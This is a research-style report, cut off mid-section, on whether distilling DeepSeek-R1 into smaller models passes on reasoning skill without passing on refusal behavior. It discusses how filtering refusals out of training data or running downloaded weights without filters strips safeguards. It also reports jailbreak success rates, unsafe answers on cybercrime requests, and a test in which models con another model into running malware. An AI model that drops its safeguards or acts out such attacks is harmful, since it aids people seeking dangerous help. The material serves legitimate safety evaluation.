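# Does Distillation into Small Models Transfer Frontier Capability Without Frontier Safety Behavior?

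## What distillation copies from teacher to student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger and costs more to run. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Distillation adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's on passages the developer has chosen.

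The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation gives the usual reasons for using it: a small student can run on a user's own device, answers faster and costs less per query. The Forum, which represents the largest American AI developers, also warns that outsiders who copy a frontier model can reproduce its capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The brief reports no tests of that claim, and the Forum's members sell access to the models that others copy, so the warning needs independent evidence.

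Much of the public evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 release of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and six students with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek built the students from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, two families of open models. A reasoning model writes out step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer, and such traces made up most of the students' training data. DeepSeek released the weights of the teacher and the students, so outside researchers can test both.

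### Three forms of distillation

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the next token can only begin a refusal or an answer. In this invented example, the teacher gives the refusal token a probability of 0.7 and the answer token 0.3. Before training, the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Each form of distillation moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's in a different way.

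Probability matching compares the two models' full sets of probabilities at every position in a text. Its usual objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the text so far, *t* the position, *v* any token in the vocabulary, and *p* with subscript T or S the probability that the teacher or student gives to *v*. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favors. In the burglary case it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. Training can reduce this to zero only by making the student start a refusal seven times in ten. The method needs the teacher's internal probabilities, which a company can get from its own models but an outsider who can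 only read a model's answers cannot.

Fine-tuning on teacher-written text needs only the answers. The developer collects texts from the teacher and trains the student to predict each token of them:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \quad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

If the teacher refused the burglar in a given sample, the student's loss on that first token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the teacher answered, the loss is 0.22. Averaged over many samples in the teacher's own proportions, the loss is 1.19, which is the divergence of 0.58 plus 0.61 from the teacher's own randomness, which no change in the student can reduce. With enough unfiltered samples, training on plain text therefore pushes the student toward the same probabilities as matching them directly. Selecting the samples breaks this equivalence. For example, a developer who discards every refusal trains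 the student to imitate a teacher that never refuses.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. A common objective is the KL divergence taken in the other direction:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When the student starts to help the burglar, it incurs a penalty of ln(0.8/0.3), about 0.98, because it gave the token it wrote a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave that token only 0.3. This kind of training is useful because it corrects the student's own mistakes. A student fine-tuned on teacher-written text sees only passages that the teacher produced, so it may never learn how to recover from a bad opening of its own. However, correcting the student this way requires the teacher to supply a probability for each token the student writes.

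All three objectives are sums over a chosen set of prompts. If that set contains no harmful requests, no term in the sum concerns them, and whatever the student then does with a harmful request has to come from its starting checkpoint or from the way it generalizes. (R1's own reinforcement learning also contains a KL term. There it penalizes R1 for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and it plays no part in training the students.)

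### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on teacher-written text. What they could have learned about safety depends on when that text became available during R1's own training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the training stages, and the supplementary information to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds details about the data.

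1. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand reasoning traces in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran a first stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good outputs. The problems came from fields such as mathematics, code and logic, where fixed rules can check the answer.
3. From the model at the end of that stage it sampled several responses to each of a large set of reasoning prompts and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped traces that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. About 600,000 samples remained.
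4. It added about 200,000 other samples, covering writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and some software engineering. Part of this came from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model.
5. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the combined set and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, this time with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for reasoning. The result was R1.

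The students branch off after step 4. DeepSeek fine-tuned each of them on the same 800,000 or so samples for two to three passes. It expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores considerably, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

DeepSeek breaks the samples down by domain. The last column below multiplies its sample counts by its average lengths.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
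|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

General material makes up 22 percent of the samples but only about 6 percent of the text, because a mathematical trace is four times as long as a general one. There is no safety category. The general samples may well include some refusals, because DeepSeek reused data from a chat model, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many. The other categories are unlikely to contain refusals, since the filter in step 3 kept responses that matched a known correct answer, and a request for a weapon recipe has no such answer.

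DeepSeek also generated the students' data before it trained the teacher with the harmlessness reward in step 5. For that reward, it trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement-learning stage. DeepSeek's model card says the samples were "generated by DeepSeek-R1", but the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint at the end of the first stage. DeepSeek does not itself conclude that this data predates the safety training, but that follows from reading its two descriptions together.

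The students missed very little improvement in reasoning by not receiving the second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the model's scores just before and just after that stage. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the score rose from 78.1 to 79.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to open-ended instructions, it rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The stage mainly changed how the model responds to its user. The comparison includes no safety benchmark, so the size of the safety gain from that stage remains unknown.

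### The six R1 students and what they started from

Distillation's results depend on the student's starting model as well as the training data. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model has been trained further to hold a conversation and, in the major model families, to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek names each student's starting checkpoint in its model card and in the *Nature* supplement, which also gives the initial learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

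| R1 student | Starting checkpoint | Kind | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base | 0.0001 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 0.00008 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.00005 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.00007 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 0.00006 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct, with safety training | 0.00002 |

Five of the six therefore had no safety training to lose. Qwen describes its 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter mathematics models as base models for completing text and better starting points for fine-tuning, and it offers separate instruct versions for chat. The largest student is the exception because it began as a finished chat assistant. It also had the lowest learning rate of the six, a fifth of the smallest student's.

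NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, lists its starting checkpoint as the instruct version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek made the model and names the base version in two places, so its account is more reliable. A safety researcher who relied on NVIDIA's listing would wrongly conclude that a low refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) showed the loss of Meta's safety training, which this student never had.

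A base model does not necessarily have a refusal rate of zero. Base models learn from web pages, which now contain a good deal of chatbot output. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to train its own base model. A base model may have picked up the phrasing of a refusal from such text without any developer intending it, so a study has to measure the starting refusal rate rather than assume it.

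### Safety in the weights and safety around the model

A developer can train a model to behave safely by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding harmless answers. The resulting behavior is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them. The developer can also use external safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and the power to close a customer's account.

DeepSeek's own website adds a safety check to R1. After each turn of a conversation, the service compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with a review prompt listing eleven safety standards, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include this check, and in DeepSeek's own tests R1 gave unsafe answers far more often without it. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service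 build something similar.

Distillation can copy trained safety behavior, because the objectives above apply to refusals as they do to any other text, but only if the training data include that behavior. If a teacher refuses every request for a weapon recipe but the developer asks it only for proofs and programs, its outputs give the student no direct training in refusing such requests. Even when the data do include refusals, only experiments can show how far the student generalizes from them, such as whether a few thousand refusals of crude requests teach it to decline a subtle one.

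Distillation does not copy external safeguards, such as a keyword list or a reviewing model, because these are separate programs and the student imitates only R1's text. If a developer collects the teacher's answers through a filtered service, the blocked answers will be missing or replaced by stock apologies, which the student may learn to write. Whoever serves the student has to build new safeguards, and if the student's weights are public, anyone who runs it privately can leave them out. For performance reasons, DeepSeek also advises users of the R1 models not to add a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a conversation. Following this advice removes a place where many companies put their safety rules.

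### Three comparisons

Suppose a distilled student refuses 30 percent of harmful requests. The base model it was trained from refuses 10 percent, the instruct model of the same family and size refuses 90 percent, and the teacher refuses 70 percent. Distillation raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, but the student's rate is still 60 points below the instruct model's and 40 points below the teacher's. Much of the disagreement about whether distillation "removes" safety comes from mixing up these three comparisons.

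Only the comparison with the starting checkpoint isolates what the distillation training did. The instruct model of the same family is the right comparison for a user choosing which of the two to download. But a gap between the R1 student and the instruct model combines the effect of R1's data with the absence of the safety training that Alibaba or Meta gave the instruct model, so it does not show that distillation destroyed anything. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) separates these effects by comparing the base model, the R1 student and the instruct model in four of the six families, with the same architecture and tokenization for all three.

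The 70-billion-parameter student does not fit that design because it starts from the instruct model. It is therefore the only R1 student in which a drop in refusals from the starting checkpoint would mean the loss of deliberate safety training. A single model is weak evidence for a general claim that distillation erodes existing refusals, especially when it is the largest of the six. Evidence for that claim has to come mainly from experiments that deliberately distill into instruct models.

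Comparing the student with its teacher shows how much of the frontier model's safety behavior carried over, which is closest to what policymakers worry about. This comparison is also the easiest to distort. The teacher is many times larger, so part of any gap may reflect size. If the tester uses the teacher through a company's service but runs the student from downloaded weights, the teacher's score includes external safeguards and the student's does not. DeepSeek acknowledges this problem in its own safety tests, where it scores R1 with and without its filter but scores other companies' models together with whatever filters surround them. A fair test runs both models from their bare weights, with the same prompts and judge.

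### The transfer ratio

Scores for mathematics and scores for refusals lie on different scales, and a gain of 20 points means different things where the teacher is 25 points ahead and where it is 80 ahead. The transfer ratio expresses the student's change as a fraction of the distance it could have covered:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{starting checkpoint}}{\text{teacher} - \text{starting checkpoint}}$$

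If the starting checkpoint scores 20 on a test, the student 60 and the teacher 80, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so distillation closed two thirds of the gap. A ratio of zero means the student's score did not change, one means it matched the teacher's, and a negative ratio means it moved further from the teacher's. If the refusal rate is 10% for the starting checkpoint, 30% for the student and 70% for the teacher, the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. A student with both sets of scores would have closed twice as large a share of the capability gap as of the refusal gap.

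The ratio is the same whether one counts refusals or harmful answers if every response is one or the other, but responses are often neither. DeepSeek's in-house safety test sorts responses into unsafe, rejected and safe, where "safe" covers a relevant reply that acknowledges the risk and offers suitable cautions. A student can learn to give such replies without refusing more often, and the two counts then give different ratios.

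Underestimating the starting checkpoint's ability also inflates the result. Base models do poorly when given a bare question, as a chat assistant would be, and better when the prompt includes a few worked examples. If the checkpoint that scored 20 would have scored 40 with such a prompt, the student's ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Some of the skill that looked transferred would then have been in the checkpoint already.

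When the teacher and the starting checkpoint score nearly the same, the ratio is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero. With a starting checkpoint at 50 and a teacher at 52, a student at 53 has a ratio of 1.5 and a student at 49 has a ratio of −0.5. On a test of 200 questions, the sampling error of a single score near 50 percent is about 3.5 points, so the two students could be equally capable. Only the raw scores are worth reporting in such cases.

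The sign can also mislead. This could happen with the 70-billion-parameter student, since a well-trained instruct model may refuse more than the teacher does. If the starting checkpoint refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, the teacher 75 percent and the student 60 percent, the ratio is −30/−15, or 2.0. That looks like more than complete transfer, but the student has lost 30 points of refusal and now refuses less than its teacher.

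## Capability tests of the DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek tested the six students on mathematics, science and code when it released them. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH-500 has 500 mostly easier ones. GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench contains dated programming problems, so a tester can pick recent ones. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports single-attempt accuracy, averaged over 8 to 64 attempts per question.

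| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on AIME (28.9 to 9.3). It scored lower on GPQA Diamond (33.8 to 49.9) and LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9). So a very small model can learn competition mathematics from a teacher and still trail an ordinary chat model in science and programming.

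DeepSeek also had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. With this method, the 70-billion-parameter student scored 86.7, the same as R1, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3. Repeated sampling can therefore make up for much of a small student's unreliability, at least on problems with short answers that a program can compare and count.

### How much of the gap the students closed

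DeepSeek published no scores for the starting checkpoints, so computing transfer ratios requires measurements from others. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports scores for the two Qwen mathematics checkpoints and their R1 students, from ten runs on each AIME and three on MATH-500. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on its own reasoning models, lists scores for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting checkpoint for the largest student. Its scores for the student match DeepSeek's to the decimal on every benchmark both companies report, so NVIDIA probably copied them from DeepSeek.

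| Student | Test | Starting checkpoint | Student | R1 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 79.8 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 70.0 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 51.7 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 39.0 | 70.0 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 0.90 |
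| Llama-70B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 79.8 | 0.82 |
| Llama-70B | AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| Llama-70B | MATH-500 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 0.88 |
| Llama-70B | GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 65.2 | 71.5 | 0.70 |

The ratio depends heavily on how hard the test is. The smallest student closed nearly three quarters of the gap on MATH-500 but only a quarter on AIME, while the largest closed more than three quarters on both. A single figure for capability transfer would obscure this difference, and an easy benchmark overstates how close small students come to their teacher on hard problems.

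These results could be inflated if test questions leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question. It acknowledges that this filter could have missed paraphrased questions, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be affected. The 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek had released the students, and the ratios for that year are close to those for 2024. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the AIME gains.

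The AIME scores are noisy, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the 7-billion-parameter student's score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points from run to run, and it moved by up to 6 points when the same model ran on different computing clusters. Averaging ten runs removes most of the run-to-run variation. The starting checkpoints could use at most 4,096 tokens per answer, against 32,768 for the students, which may have lowered the checkpoints' scores somewhat.

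A larger concern is that the ratio includes gains the student could have made without a teacher. The same tests include Oat-Zero, which used reinforcement learning with no teacher to train the two Qwen mathematics checkpoints. It raised the smaller one's MATH-500 score from 51.7 to 73.5 and the larger one's from 64.3 to 79.4. With Oat-Zero's scores as the baseline, the MATH-500 ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.48 for the smaller student and from 0.90 to 0.82 for the larger. Oat-Zero gained little on AIME 2024, so the ratios there fall less, from 0.25 to 0.20 and from 0.53 to 0.47. R1's traces therefore made the clearest difference on the hard problems.

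GPQA scores for the other three starting checkpoints come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models. Its test set-up differs from DeepSeek's and may not use the Diamond subset, so the ratios of 0.54 for the Llama-8B student, 0.73 for Qwen-14B and 0.71 for Qwen-32B are rough. The Llama checkpoint scored 22.7 and the Qwen-14B checkpoint 24.8, about what guessing among four options would give. After 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, the Llama checkpoint scored 20.2 and the Qwen-14B checkpoint 50.0. Much of the Qwen-14B student's apparent gain was therefore possible without R1, and its ratio falls to 0.42 when measured from 50.0. Reinforcement learning did not raise the Llama checkpoint's score, so the Llama student's gain can't be explained this way.

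None of these sources gives a LiveCodeBench score for any of the six starting checkpoints, so a proper transfer ratio for code isn't available.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

One DeepSeek experiment isolates the value of having a teacher. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting checkpoint of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 sampled responses per step, that is over five million attempts. DeepSeek trained the student on only about 800,000 teacher-written samples. The third model below is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with scores from *Llama-Nemotron*.

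| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 96.2 | 58.8 | 63.4 |

The student scored higher than the checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. If the reinforcement-learning result is what the checkpoint could achieve alone, training on R1's traces closed 78 percent of the remaining gap to R1 on AIME, 66 percent on LiveCodeBench and 43 percent on GPQA Diamond. This measure is stricter than the ordinary transfer ratio and also gives a figure for code.

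DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models needs enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distillation. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it beat the R1 student on three of the four tests, which weakens the second claim. The two companies used different data and training lengths, and the LiveCodeBench dates differ slightly, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning run fell well short of what a model of this size can reach.

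The teacher seems to matter more at smaller sizes. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A later attempt with Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the instruct version of that model. The R1 student of the same size, built from a newer checkpoint, scored 55.5.

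Students trained only by imitation have so far scored no higher than their teacher. NVIDIA's largest Llama-Nemotron model, which is far bigger than the R1 students, scored 66.4 on GPQA Diamond after fine-tuning on teacher-written text, against 71.5 for R1. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 76.0. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that most attempts to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student with reinforcement learning made no significant difference. The exception was DeepScaleR, which raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 28.7 to 37.0 and held up across the other tests.

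By May 2025, NVIDIA's small Llama-Nemotron model had beaten the January 2025 scores of the similarly sized Llama-8B student, with 61.3 against 50.4 on AIME 2024, 54.1 against 49.0 on GPQA Diamond, and 46.6 against 39.6 on LiveCodeBench. Nearly all of the improvement on the first two tests was present after fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning data, before later training stages. Developers have since had more than a year to improve both teachers and data, so the R1 students' scores are a lower bound on what distillation can do at each size in 2026, and probably well below what is now possible.

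### Reasoning and stored facts

A reasoning trace can teach a student to check its work or try a second approach, but it can teach only the facts it contains. DeepSeek's samples were mostly mathematics and code, so one would expect the students to get their way of reasoning from R1 and most of their knowledge from their starting checkpoints.

*ReJump* (2025) maps each reasoning trace as a tree of intermediate steps, plus the jumps a model makes between them. On MATH-500 and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the R1 students' maps mostly resembled the teacher's more than the starting checkpoint's. The students' individual attempts succeeded less often than the checkpoint's, but the students got more final answers right because they tried more solutions and more varied ones. At least part of what they learned from R1, then, was to keep searching for solutions.

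There is less evidence about the students' factual knowledge. R1 scored 30.1 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, but DeepSeek reported no such test for the students. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) compares two of them on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored well below the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, although it was slightly ahead on average across the reasoning tests. The paper attributes the lower MuSiQue score to weaker memorization. Both students trained on the same samples, so the difference most likely comes from their starting checkpoints, but the comparison can't show whether distillation added or removed any facts.

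To measure the effect of distillation, a test must compare the same model before and after it. Zhao, Sui and colleagues made this comparison in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) using MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. They tested the largest R1 student and three models that other groups had distilled from larger reasoning models into Qwen instruct models. They also ran IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions.

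| Starting checkpoint | Student | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 student Llama-70B | 70.54 | 71.57 | 89.83 | 76.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | 67.07 | 58.13 | 77.26 | 54.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | 54.44 | 39.04 | 67.84 | 34.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 67.07 | 43.77 | 77.26 | 37.34 |

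The R1 student gained about one point on this exam. R1 itself scores 84.0 in DeepSeek's tests, so the transfer ratio is roughly 0.08, meaning most of R1's advantage over Llama did not transfer. The same student's ratio on AIME 2024 is 0.82. The set-ups differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The other three students got worse, and OpenThinker-7B lost 15 points. The students that lost most on MMLU-Pro also lost most on IFEval, in exactly the same order, so some of the lost MMLU-Pro points may reflect rambling or wrongly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. Zhao and colleagues raised the IFEval score of s1.1-32B by 60 percent without retraining, by replacing its reasoning with a short summary written by GPT-4o. They attribute the IFEval losses to reasoning that focuses on the content of a request and neglects its format. A test of factual recall with no reasoning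 trace would distinguish lost knowledge from poorly presented answers.

OpenThinker-7B had gains as well as losses. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, it scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, against 12.3 for the Qwen instruct model it started from. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found similarly uneven results for the R1 students. Distillation raised logical reasoning scores by 9.50 percent in the Qwen models and 19.92 percent in the Llama models, but raised overall scores by only 1.63 and 2.65 percent. Several students got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

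### Hazardous knowledge

The usual public test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). The questions are meant to stand in for knowledge too sensitive to publish. To check that they do, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) compared two models' scores on the public biology questions with their scores on 122 unpublished questions that were more dangerous, and found the scores similar.

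No published study appears to compare an R1 student with its starting checkpoint on WMDP. Claims that R1's distillation transferred hazardous knowledge therefore rest on inference from other tests, which support different conclusions. WMDP rewards recall, and *ICCU* notes that the benchmark's material overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining text, so a starting checkpoint may already know much of it. In that case, the MMLU-Pro result for the largest R1 student would suggest little change in its WMDP score. But the same student gained 15 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires reasoning with scientific knowledge. Planning or troubleshooting a dangerous procedure may resemble GPQA more than a recall test.

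The choice of training data could change the balance. Early versions of NVIDIA's small Llama-Nemotron model did poorly on GPQA's chemistry questions, and adding more chemistry samples to the training data helped. DeepSeek's data contained very little science, so results from the R1 students provide little evidence about a student whose developer set out to copy a teacher's skill in chemistry or biology. OpenAI's experiments on cyber skills provide more direct evidence about that case.

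### How useful the unsafe answers are

A student that answers a harmful request may still give poor help. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, measured the quality of unsafe answers separately from how often models gave them. They compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the R1 student built from it, and DeepSeek-V3 with R1, on requests that government regulations or company policies treat as risky. For each pair, they kept only the questions both models had answered unsafely, so that differences in refusals would not affect the scores. They then scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how helpful a response is.

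In both pairs, the reasoning model's unsafe answers scored as more helpful, and Zhou and colleagues also found them more detailed and better structured. But reward models can give higher scores for detail and structure alone, and the scores from these two don't measure whether the advice would work. This is good evidence that distillation made the unsafe answers look more useful, but weaker evidence that it made them more dangerous.

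In a second test, each model tried to deceive another model, which played the victim, into revealing sensitive information or running malicious software. The test covered 200 conversations, and Llama 3.3 graded the attacker's skills from 0 to 5.

| Skill | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1 student Llama-70B | R1 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2.12 | 2.31 | 3.78 | 0.11 |
| Rapport | 1.09 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 0.77 |
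| Argumentation | 1.63 | 1.91 | 3.03 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.61 | 1.96 | 2.89 | 0.27 |

The student closed about 27 percent of the gap on average, far less than it did in mathematics, and more than half of its gain came from rapport. Refusals explain little of the difference, since all three models attacked in at least 96 percent of conversations. The scores may be biased because Llama 3.3 graded its own attacks as well as the other models'. If it favored its own style, the true gain from distillation is larger than the table shows. Even a modest bias would matter, since the student gained only 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

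DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.17 in the same test, above the student. V3 shares R1's base model but not its reasoning training. A good part of R1's lead over Llama in social engineering may therefore come from its much larger base model, which a student cannot acquire by training on R1's proofs and programs.

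## Safety tests of the DeepSeek-R1 students

A student can copy only the safety behavior that its teacher shows. If R1 itself answers many harmful requests, a student that also answers them may be imitating R1 faithfully, and its behavior is weak evidence of how a more cautious teacher's student would behave. Interpreting the students' scores therefore requires R1's own scores.

### R1's own safety record

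*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes DeepSeek's safety report on R1. For several tests, the report gives one score for R1 alone and another for R1 with risk control, the keyword filter and reviewing model that DeepSeek runs on its website. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | Measure | R1, bare weights | R1 with risk control | DeepSeek-V3, bare weights |
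|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Safe | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 |
| In-house questions | Unsafe | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| In-house questions | Refused | 5.6 | 27.3 | 8.1 |
| In-house questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe | 85.9 | 4.3 | 36.4 |
| In-house questions in 50 languages | Safety score | 74.2 | 85.9 | 75.3 |

HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests. The in-house set has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 subjects ranging from religious discrimination to cybercrime. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek attached these questions to text from 2,232 templates designed to keep a model from refusing.

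The HarmBench score makes R1 look worse than it is. On the five other public benchmarks in the report, which cover dangerous requests, social bias and attempts to provoke bad behavior, R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5, close to the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek says R1 scored low on HarmBench because it fails to refuse requests for copyrighted material, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". The report gives no score without those requests, so how much they lowered the result is unknown. R1's reasoning traces also lowered it, since the bare model's score rose to 58.0 when DeepSeek hid them.

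R1's weakness is clearer on the in-house questions. Without the filter, a quarter of its answers were unsafe, compared with 13.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, another open model. On illegal and criminal requests, 28.9 percent of R1's unfiltered answers were unsafe, the highest rate of any model DeepSeek tested. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles these requests exceptionally well, but its figures support this only with the filter on.

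R1 also rarely refuses outright. It refused about 6 percent of the questions in the in-house set and answered about 69 percent safely without refusing. A student that imitated R1 perfectly would mostly learn to answer with cautions.

The weaknesses persisted in R1-0528, the version that DeepSeek released in May 2025. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested it on newly generated harmful requests, 20 in each category. R1-0528 gave harmful answers to 75 percent of the cybercrime requests and 40 percent of those about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, but to none of the harassment requests. The rate was 30 percent across all categories and 39.6 percent on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. With so few requests per category, a single category's score could easily be off by ten points.

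R1 is therefore fairly safe on simple public benchmarks, but weak on cybercrime and, without the filter, against DeepSeek's own jailbreaks. Tests of its students can show how this uneven behavior transfers, but not whether students would inherit reliable refusal from a teacher that had it. These scores are also for the finished R1, and the earlier checkpoint that generated the students' reasoning data may have been less safe.

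### The largest student before and after distillation

Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a model with deliberate safety training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues gave that model, the student and R1 the same unsafe requests from three tests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The Code Interpreter test has 500 prompts designed to get a model with access to a programming environment to run malicious code or break out of its restrictions. A response counted as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the request.

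| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, safe | R1 student Llama-70B, safe | R1, safe | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | Not meaningful |
| MITRE | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| Code Interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 1.31 |

The student was less safe than its starting checkpoint on every test, but the three results have different explanations.

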